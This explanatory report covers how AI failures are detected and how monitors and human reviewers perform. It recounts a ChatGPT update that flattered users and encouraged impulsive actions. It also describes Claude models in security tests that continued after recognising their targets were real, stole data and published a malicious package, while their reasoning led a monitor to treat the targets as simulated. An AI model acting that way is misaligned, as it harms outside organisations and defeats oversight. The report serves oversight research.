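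On Thursday, April 24, 2025, OpenAI began to release an update that made ChatGPT sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the release was complete on Friday, and the problem was clear by Sunday, about three days after the release began. Staff changed the model's instructions on Sunday night and began to restore the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI describes possible risks to users' mental health but gives no measure of harm.

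Before the release, some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. The automated tests looked good, although none of those required for release measured sycophancy, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. OpenAI released it and later called this the wrong decision.

The testers' misgivings were a leading indicator, but nobody knew how reliable they were. OpenAI had made only five major updates to the model since May 2024, too few to show how often testers have doubts about harmless updates. The trial was a poor indicator because the new training had rewarded the model partly for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up, so users predictably liked the result.

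### Anthropic's three faults, August 2025

Complaints came early in this case but were hard to interpret. On August 5, 2025, a routing error began to send some requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers, and two more faults followed on August 25 and 26. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, users began to report worse answers in early August. The company did not open an investigation until late August, and it corrected the routing on September 4, 30 days after the error began. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the public status page for the incident, did not list the model Opus 3 as affected until September 12. Anthropic did not measure any harm resulting from the degraded answers.

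The routing error at first affected 0.8 percent of requests to Sonnet 4. On August 29, a routine change to how the servers shared their work made it much more common, and in the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16 percent. The first complaints didn't stand out because the error affected so few requests. If users complain about 1 percent of normal answers and 10 percent of degraded ones, an error that affects 0.8 percent of requests raises the complaint rate from 1.00 to 1.07 percent. An error that affects 16 percent of requests raises it to 2.44 percent.

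Complaints rose sharply on August 29, but Anthropic did not immediately connect them with that day's change. Its evaluations had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. Engineers had seen a sign of one of the other faults even earlier, in December 2024, when they found that the software sometimes dropped the most likely next word. They added a workaround, then removed it in August because they believed they had fixed the cause. Removing it exposed a deeper fault.

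### Break-ins during security tests, 2026

Of the three cases, the one with the longest delay also involved the clearest harm. Anthropic tests its models' hacking skills in exercises where the model must break into a fictional company's computers. According to the instructions, the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected, and Claude models broke into real organisations' systems.

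Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) dates the earliest of the first three incidents to April. The company began searching its records on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed a break-in by its own models. It found all three incidents the next day, among 141,006 test runs. It notified the organisations on July 27, and the two it could reach had not noticed the incidents.

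That search missed some runs that also had internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September 2026, reports a fourth incident, from January. Staff found it about seven months later, in August, while preparing records for METR, an outside evaluation organisation. A wider scan of roughly 481 million records found no further incident of similar severity.

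The models caused real harm. One took login details and several hundred rows of data from a company's database. Another, Claude Mythos 5, published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed within about an hour. The model then used stolen login details to enter a security company's systems.

Much of the evidence was in the records while the runs were under way. Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package would be a real attack if the internet were real, then talked itself out of the idea. The model that took the database rows recognised in all four of its runs that the target was real, but continued. Each run in the four incidents involved 10 to 34 hours of active work, so a person or program monitoring the records would probably have had time to intervene. A check of the internet connection before the tests would have come even earlier. Anthropic's pre-release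 tests gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe, though the company had described milder forms in earlier reports.

| Case | Began | Operator recognised it | Delay | Visible earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic update | April 24, 2025 | April 27, 2025 | 3 days | Testers' misgivings before release |
| Routing error | August 5, 2025 | Late August at the earliest | About 3 weeks or more | Complaints from early August |
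| First three break-ins | From April 2026 | July 24, 2026 | Up to about 3 months | The models' written reasoning, the open connection |
| Fourth break-in | January 2026 | August 2026 | About 7 months | The open connection |

The cause of an incident can remain in doubt after the incident is discovered. In July, Anthropic thought the break-ins were closer to an operational failure than to a problem with the models' behaviour. By September, after rerunning parts of the records with altered evidence, it had concluded that the models had been reckless and that their reasoning had been biased towards continuing.

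### Deadlines for reporting incidents

Legal reporting deadlines usually run from when a company learns of an incident, not from when it happens. Under Article 73 of the EU's AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must report a serious incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. These duties matter in practice only once the Act's rules for high-risk systems apply. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act gives developers of the most capable models 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

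With a 15-day limit that starts at discovery, a company that discovers a January incident in August can report it on time more than seven months after the event. The deadlines shorten the delay between discovery and reporting, but the three cases suggest that most of the delay comes before discovery.

### No harm in 10,000 decisions

An operator with no incidents may have a safe system, or may not have run it for long enough. The highest harm rate p that is still compatible with n harmless decisions, at 95 percent confidence, follows from the same calculation as the guaranteed share of successful runs earlier. When p is small, the chance of a clean record is about e⁻ᵖⁿ:

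**e⁻ᵖⁿ = 0.05, so p = ln(20) / n ≈ 3 / n**

After 10,000 decisions without harm, an operator can be 95 percent confident only that the rate of harm is below 3 in 10,000. A service that makes a million decisions a year could still harm up to 300 people in that time. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million takes 3 million decisions without harm, which would take an operator making 1,000 decisions a day more than eight years.

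The calculation assumes that the operator would have noticed every harm. If the operator notices only a quarter of them, the limit becomes 3 / (0.25 × 10,000), or 12 in 10,000. For new loans, the share to use in place of 0.25 is the proportion of defaults that have had time to appear.

It also assumes that the decisions are independent and conditions stay the same. Even if the shop handled ten thousand refunds correctly before Monday's update, it could infer almost nothing from them about the refunds it paid on Wednesday, when the date lookup was broken.

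### Do near misses predict serious accidents?

Because serious harm is rare, safety researchers often count near misses instead. A near miss is a lagging indicator of one event, such as a car cutting in too closely, and may be a leading indicator of a larger one, such as a crash. *How good are deep learning methods for automated road safety analysis* (2025) describes the reasoning behind the safety pyramid, a well-known diagram with fatal crashes at the top and injuries, property damage and near misses in increasingly wide layers below. Waiting for crashes is slow, and crash reports often leave out what the drivers did beforehand.

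Near misses can reveal a problem much sooner than crashes. A fleet of self-driving cars might average four injury crashes and 400 near misses a year. If a software update doubled both, the fleet would have about eight crashes in the following year, but even without the update it would have eight or more by chance about one year in twenty. Near misses would rise from about 33 to 67 a month, which is far too large a change to be chance, so the operator would know within a month.

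This works only if near misses and crashes rise and fall together, and researchers disagree about how far they do. In the 1980s, the US Federal Highway Administration published guidelines for counting traffic conflicts, reasoning that places with many conflicts are also more prone to crashes. *From Lagging to Leading* (2026) presents hard braking as a valid indicator of crash risk on individual stretches of road. Researchers have also used near-crashes and sudden manoeuvres to study distraction, tiredness and teenage drivers.

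*Simulating the Unseen* (2025) argues that measures of near misses can rank situations by severity but can't give the risk of a crash. A common measure is time to collision, the distance to the vehicle ahead divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. At a distance of 30 metres and a closing speed of 20 metres per second, it is 1.5 seconds. Many encounters below 1.5 seconds end safely, and there is no agreed threshold for danger unless the time is very short. The link between near misses and crashes also varies with the place, the threshold and the study design.

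These positions can be reconciled. An operator deciding which junction to examine first needs only a ranking, which near misses can provide, but the same counts can't show that a fleet has fewer than one death per hundred million miles. The mining data described earlier fit this pattern, since near misses were associated with later deaths at the same mine but were a weak warning for any single mine.

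Relying on near-miss counts is riskier for automated vehicles, because a software change can alter how a car avoids crashes. A car that brakes harder and sooner may have more hard-braking events but fewer crashes. Uber's decision to disable emergency braking before its fatal 2018 crash would have reduced hard-braking events while removing a protection against crashes. After each major update, an operator therefore needs to check again whether near misses still predict crashes, which requires data on actual crashes.

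### Testing alarms against real harm

Lagging signals measure the harm itself, which a probe score or drift statistic can't do. They are also needed to test whether a leading signal works, because nobody can calculate its detection rate without knowing which cases failed.

Anthropic ran the records of its first three break-ins through several monitors that had not been active during the tests. One monitor, which checks a coding agent's actions before they run, would have denied 66 percent of Mythos 5's actions and 55 percent of another model's, but only 7 percent of the third model's. Anthropic judged that this monitor would have stopped two of the three incidents.

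A monitor that reads records afterwards flagged only about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to classify the targets as simulated. When the researchers removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50 percent. The real incident exposed a weakness that could also affect other monitors that read a model's reasoning.

Anthropic's cyberattack classifiers would have given the earliest warning, within the first 7,000 tokens. But they were probably reacting to the instructions, which described an attack exercise, and would have flagged harmless exercises too. Anthropic leaves them off during such tests because they flag so much.

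Three incidents are too few to measure how reliably a monitor detects failures. If it catches two of the three, the 95 percent confidence interval for its detection rate runs from about 9 to 99 percent. An operator needs many confirmed failures for a useful estimate, but will hopefully never have that many cases of serious harm.

A confirmed failure can also help people design an earlier alarm. Wu reviewed the first 15 silent incidents and found that the checks in place beforehand would have fully prevented none of them and given a partial warning of two. In 12 cases, those checks failed because they did not cover that kind of problem at all. The checks added afterwards would have at least partly blocked a repeat of 13 of the incidents.

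## When is a warning good enough to act on?

How reliable an alarm has to be depends on the response it triggers. When failures are rare, most alarms are false, even if the monitor catches nearly every failure, and some interventions spoil more runs than they rescue. An alarm can therefore be a poor reason for an operator to interrupt a system. If 99 alarms in 100 are false, running an automatic check that uses few resources can still be worthwhile, but stopping the run usually isn't.

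### Rare failures make most alarms false

Suppose a system makes a million decisions, of which 100 are harmful. A monitor catches 90 percent of the harmful decisions and wrongly flags 1 percent of the harmless ones. It raises 90 correct alarms and 9,999 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in 100 is real. A person who needs two minutes to check each alarm would spend about 336 hours finding those 90 harmful decisions.

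If f is the share of decisions that are harmful, d the detection rate and a the false alarm rate, then:

**precision = f × d / (f × d + (1 − f) × a)**

The table keeps the detection rate at 90 percent.

| Harmful decisions | Precision at a 1% false alarm rate | False alarm rate at which half the alarms are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 83% | 4.7% |
| 1 in 100 | 48% | 0.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8% | 0.09% |
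| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% | 0.009% |

A rate of 0.009 percent means one false alarm per 11,000 harmless decisions. By the rule of 3 / n from the previous section, an operator would need about 33,000 harmless decisions with no false alarms to be 95 percent confident of a rate that low. Many of the studies described so far had a few hundred healthy runs or fewer.

Warnings are more precise on benchmarks than they would be in systems that rarely fail, because agents fail so many benchmark tasks. The coding monitor from Wang and colleagues had a precision of 76 percent and raised false alarms on about 5 percent of successful runs, but a third of all runs failed. If only 1 percent had failed, the same detection and false alarm rates would have given a precision of about 6 percent.

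### Fifty checks in one run

False alarms add up over the steps of a run, as they do over the tokens of a response. If n checks are independent, the share of healthy runs with at least one false alarm is:

**1 − (1 − a)ⁿ**

With 50 checks at 1 percent each, that is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or 39 percent.

Checks within a run are rarely independent, because an unusual but harmless request can set off many of them. If all 50 checks always fired together, only 1 percent of healthy runs would have a false alarm. If they fired together only within blocks of ten, about 5 percent would. Both cases still average 50 false alarms per 100 runs, but correlation concentrates them in fewer runs.

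Correlation also makes repeated checks less useful for detection, since 50 checks that always agree are no more likely to catch a failure than one. Operators rarely know how strongly the checks are correlated, so setting the threshold from whole healthy runs, as described earlier, is safer.

### The cost of three responses

The rule for when an agent should ask a person, described earlier, extends to any response to an alarm. An operator should act when:

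**p × harm avoided > cost of intervening**

Here p is the chance of failure given the alarm. If the operator knows only that the alarm went off, the best estimate of p is the monitor's precision. The harm avoided is less than the full harm if the response works only some of the time, and zero if the response comes too late.

The online shop from earlier sections could respond to an alarm about a $240 refund in three ways. The costs and success rates in the table are invented.

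| Response | Cost | Harm avoided if the refund is wrong | Lowest p that justifies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause for a second automatic check | $0.10 | $192 (the check catches 80%) | 0.05% |
| Hand over to a person | $6 | $228 (the person catches 95%) | 2.6% |
| Stop and refuse the refund | $60 in lost business if the refund was correct | $240 | 20% |

Refusing a refund costs the shop money only if the refund was correct, so refusal breaks even when 240 × p equals 60 × (1 − p), which happens at 20 percent. An alarm with a precision of 0.9 percent justifies the automatic check but neither of the other responses. When p is high enough to justify several responses, the shop should choose the one with the largest net gain. With these figures, the best choice is the automatic check up to 16 percent, a person from 16 to 75 percent, and refusal only above 75 percent.

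The thresholds fall as the possible harm grows. If a mistake would cost $1 million, paying a person $6 to look is worthwhile even when the chance of failure is below one in 100,000. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) set a penalty of 50 for letting through an action that should have been blocked and a penalty of 1 for asking a person about a safe one. On 125 deliberately difficult actions by coding agents, the policy with the lowest penalty was to ask about almost everything. Turan chose the 50-to-1 ratio, and a smaller ratio would have favoured fewer questions.

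### Interventions that backfire

The cost rule is harder to apply when the intervention itself can cause a failure. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model as a critic that predicts whether an agent will fail its task. The critic's AUROC was 0.94 on tasks outside its training data. When it predicted failure, the software either undid the agent's last action and let the agent try again, or kept the action and added a warning.

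On HotPotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, one agent's success rate fell from 64 percent to between 35 and 39 percent, depending on the type of intervention. A second agent lost 2 to 7 percentage points, and a third lost up to 4. All three also did worse on GAIA, though that test had only 30 tasks.

Vasudev and colleagues explain the results with two rates. The recovery rate, r, is the share of failing runs that the intervention turns into successes. The disruption rate, d, is the share of successful runs that it turns into failures. If p is now the share of runs that fail without any intervention, then:

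**change in success rate = p × r − (1 − p) × d**

Intervening helps only if the agent's failure rate, p, is greater than d / (r + d), where r is the share of failing runs that the intervention rescues and d is the share of successful runs that it causes to fail. In a pilot study of 50 tasks in ALFWorld, a simulated household, r was about 12 percent and d about 56 percent, so the threshold was 0.56 / 0.68, or 82 percent. The agent failed 89 percent of the time, and the formula predicted a gain of about 5 percentage points. In the full test of 202 tasks, the best intervention raised the success rate from 5.8 to 8.6 percent, a gain of 2.8 points.

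The 50-task pilot is inexpensive and would have warned an operator against the worst interventions. But an agent that succeeds 11 percent of the time produces only about five successes in 50 tasks, so the estimate of d is rough even if the pilot repeats each task a few times. With such a rough estimate, a failure rate of 89 percent is too close to a threshold of 82 percent to be reassuring.

On HotPotQA, one agent solved 57 percent of the questions without intervention, 51 percent with the critic, and 49 percent with the same number of interventions at random moments. Nearly all the damage came from interventions in the first two steps, when the agent often already had the right answer and then abandoned it. Waiting until after the fifth step to intervene gave 53 percent, still below the result without intervention. Even a critic with perfect foresight, intervening only in runs that would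 otherwise fail, would have raised success by only 4 to 8 points across the three agents.

These tests measured failed tasks rather than harm, and the AUROC of 0.94 is pooled across tasks.

### Stopping and restarting runs

An operator can avoid confusing an agent by ending its run instead of correcting it. Wang and colleagues tested this with their coding monitor. The table gives their results for Qwen3.6-27B. The success rates for stopping alone are calculated from the share of runs stopped and the monitor's precision.

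| Response to an alarm | Target false alarm rate per successful run | Tasks solved | Change in tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | – | 66.6% | – |
| Stop | 5% | About 63% | −20% |
| Stop | 25% | About 51% | −49% |
| Start again from scratch | 25% | 66.8% | +18% |
| Start again with the earlier edits available | 10% | 69.8% | +30% |
| Start again with the earlier edits available | 25% | 71.8% | +44% |

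Stopping runs without restarting them always loses some successes. Restarting from scratch only offset that loss, because 27.5 percent of the interrupted runs that would have succeeded failed on the second attempt. When the new run could inspect the old run's code changes and choose whether to use them, that share fell to 8.8 percent. The new run did not receive the old run's reasoning, because summaries of it tended to lead the agent back into the same mistake.

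A false alarm rate of 25 percent can therefore be acceptable when the response to an alarm preserves most of the agent's work. When Wang and colleagues tried a published method that gives the agent written feedback, it raised a weaker model's success rate by 4.2 percentage points but lowered Qwen3.6-27B's by 3.2, which supports Vasudev and colleagues' warning about corrections during a run.

Earlier alarms save more tokens, even at the same detection rate. On runs by the weaker Qwen3.5-9B, the trained monitor and a simple step counter each caught 34.7 percent of failures at the 5 percent setting. The monitor saved 15.7 percent of tokens and the step counter 10.9 percent, because the counter's alarms came later.

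*EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) stops runs for a different purpose, to make benchmarks cheaper. It ends a run once it can confidently predict success or failure, and records the prediction as the result. This removed 13 to 26 percent of steps, and 89 to 97 percent of the predictions were right. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of coding tasks, the failure predictor stopped 14.4 percent of runs with 96.7 percent precision. Shi and colleagues don't report a false alarm rate, but these figures imply that fewer than 1 percent of successful runs were stopped as failures, if at least half the runs succeeded.

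That accuracy might not carry over to a deployed agent. The system learned from other agents' attempts at the same benchmark, and for some tasks it also compared the agent's work with a reference solution. A wrong prediction slightly distorts a benchmark score, but in deployment it would end a customer's task.

Saving tokens also helps only if the operator has a better use for them. In replays by Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues, stopping runs with an early monitor solved 17 to 49 fewer tasks, out of 250, than choosing tasks by difficulty and letting them finish. Adding the monitor to that strategy brought no gain, as expected, because its within-task AUROC was far below the 0.84 to 0.93 needed to break even.

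### A cheap monitor before a costly check

Operators can raise precision by running a cheap monitor on every decision and a costlier check only on the cases it flags. In the example of a million decisions, the cheap monitor flags 90 harmful cases and 9,999 harmless ones. Suppose the shop's $0.10 check then classifies 80 percent of those harmful cases and 2 percent of the harmless ones as harmful.

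| | Harmful cases flagged | Harmless cases flagged | Precision | Cost of the $0.10 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap monitor alone | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% | – |
| Costly check on every decision | 80 | 19,998 | 0.4% | $100,000 |
| Cheap monitor, then costly check | 72 | 200 | 26% | $1,009 |

A precision of 26 percent is high enough to justify a person's time reviewing the warnings. Reaching it meant missing 18 harmful cases that the lightweight monitor had caught but the more intensive check cleared.

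This calculation assumes that the two monitors make unrelated mistakes. If both tend to flag large refunds, the costly monitor might confirm 60 percent of the cheap monitor's false alarms, even though it flags only 2 percent of all harmless decisions. The pair would then raise about 6,070 alarms, of which only 1.2 percent would be real. That is barely better than the cheap monitor alone and too low to justify a $6 review.

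Shared mistakes also matter when either monitor alone can trigger an alarm. Two monitors that each miss 10 percent of failures would together miss 1 percent if their misses were unrelated, but 10 percent if they missed the same cases. Adding a weaker monitor that uses different evidence may therefore help a lot more than adding a second copy of the same monitor, which would catch no additional failures.

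Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives figures for a real system that checks a coding agent's actions before they run. A model first acts as a fast filter, making a one-word decision, and then reasons through anything it flagged.

| | False alarm rate per harmless action | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage removed about 95 percent of the false alarms but also allowed some dangerous actions. The miss rates are imprecise because they come from only 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to.

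A false alarm rate of 0.4 percent per action would interrupt 18 percent of healthy runs with 50 independent actions. Anthropic can tolerate this because the agent usually needs only one retry after a blocked action. The system calls in a person only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. If every alarm ended the session, the same rate would be a serious problem for long tasks.

### Alarm fatigue in hospitals

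The calculations so far assume that a person examines the thousandth alarm as carefully as the first. Hospitals have used software for decades to warn doctors about allergies, doses and drug interactions, and doctors dismiss most of the warnings. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies in which clinicians overrode between 46 and 96 percent of alerts. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* found that clinicians at two Saudi hospitals overrode 95 percent of about 4.4 million alerts.

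A high override rate may reflect poor alerts rather than careless doctors. Across the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, expert reviewers judged between 29 and 100 percent of overrides appropriate. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses* found that only 28 of 382 alerts, or 7.3 percent, were clinically relevant, although the sample came from drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode. But inappropriate overrides may harm patients. Five of the 23 studies examined harm, and according to Poly and colleagues, all five found more adverse drug effects from inappropriate overrides.

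*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) examined possible causes of the fatigue, using 112 clinicians' responses to more than a million reminders about recommended care. Clinicians were 30 percent less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder per visit, and 10 percent less likely for each increase of five percentage points in the share of reminders that were repeats.

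The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference, and responses to new reminders did not fade over the following months. This was an observational study, but it suggests that removing repeated and uninformative alerts would do more good than reducing the clinicians' workload.

### People who approve an agent's actions

The best evidence on people overseeing AI comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company had 1,053 paid testers work with a coding agent that asked permission for its actions. Once in each session, the researchers replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6 percent of the time, while Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

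Testers rejected about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. The decline looks like alarm fatigue, which explains only a small part of the problem because even fresh testers missed five in six dangerous commands. The testers had little to lose in the test environment, and people may be more careful with their own files. Anthropic was also making the case for its own product.

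Reports from real use suggest that many warnings aren't good enough to act on. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging users' files, and weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31 cases, the approval prompt didn't make clear what the command would do. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) also described clicking through familiar prompts and becoming less careful over time.

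The direction of the hospital results carries over to agent oversight, but the rates don't. Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission prompts, which resembles a hospital override rate, but most of those prompts concern safe actions that no monitor has flagged as suspicious. Agent oversight may also be harder in one respect, because the supervisor is judging a command they didn't write and sometimes don't understand, whereas a doctor who overrides an alert knows the patient and chose the drug.

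People pay attention when they can judge what they are being asked to approve. Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the plans the agent presents for approval, compared with 3 percent of individual permission requests. Human review may therefore be more useful for a few important decisions than for every command, though users may also reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety.

Turan simulated a reviewer who tires as alarms accumulate. The reviewer was perfectly reliable for the first 25 reviews, then lost 2 percentage points of reliability with each further review, down to a minimum of 20 percent. Of the dangerous actions, 57 percent got through when the monitor sent all 125 actions to the reviewer, and 42 percent got through when it sent only the riskiest 64 percent.

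This result follows from the assumed decline, which Turan did not measure in real people. But if reviewers tire in a similar way, a false alarm costs the shop more than the $6 review, because it also makes the reviewer more likely to miss the next wrong refund. The threshold for handing a case to a person should then rise with the number of cases already waiting.
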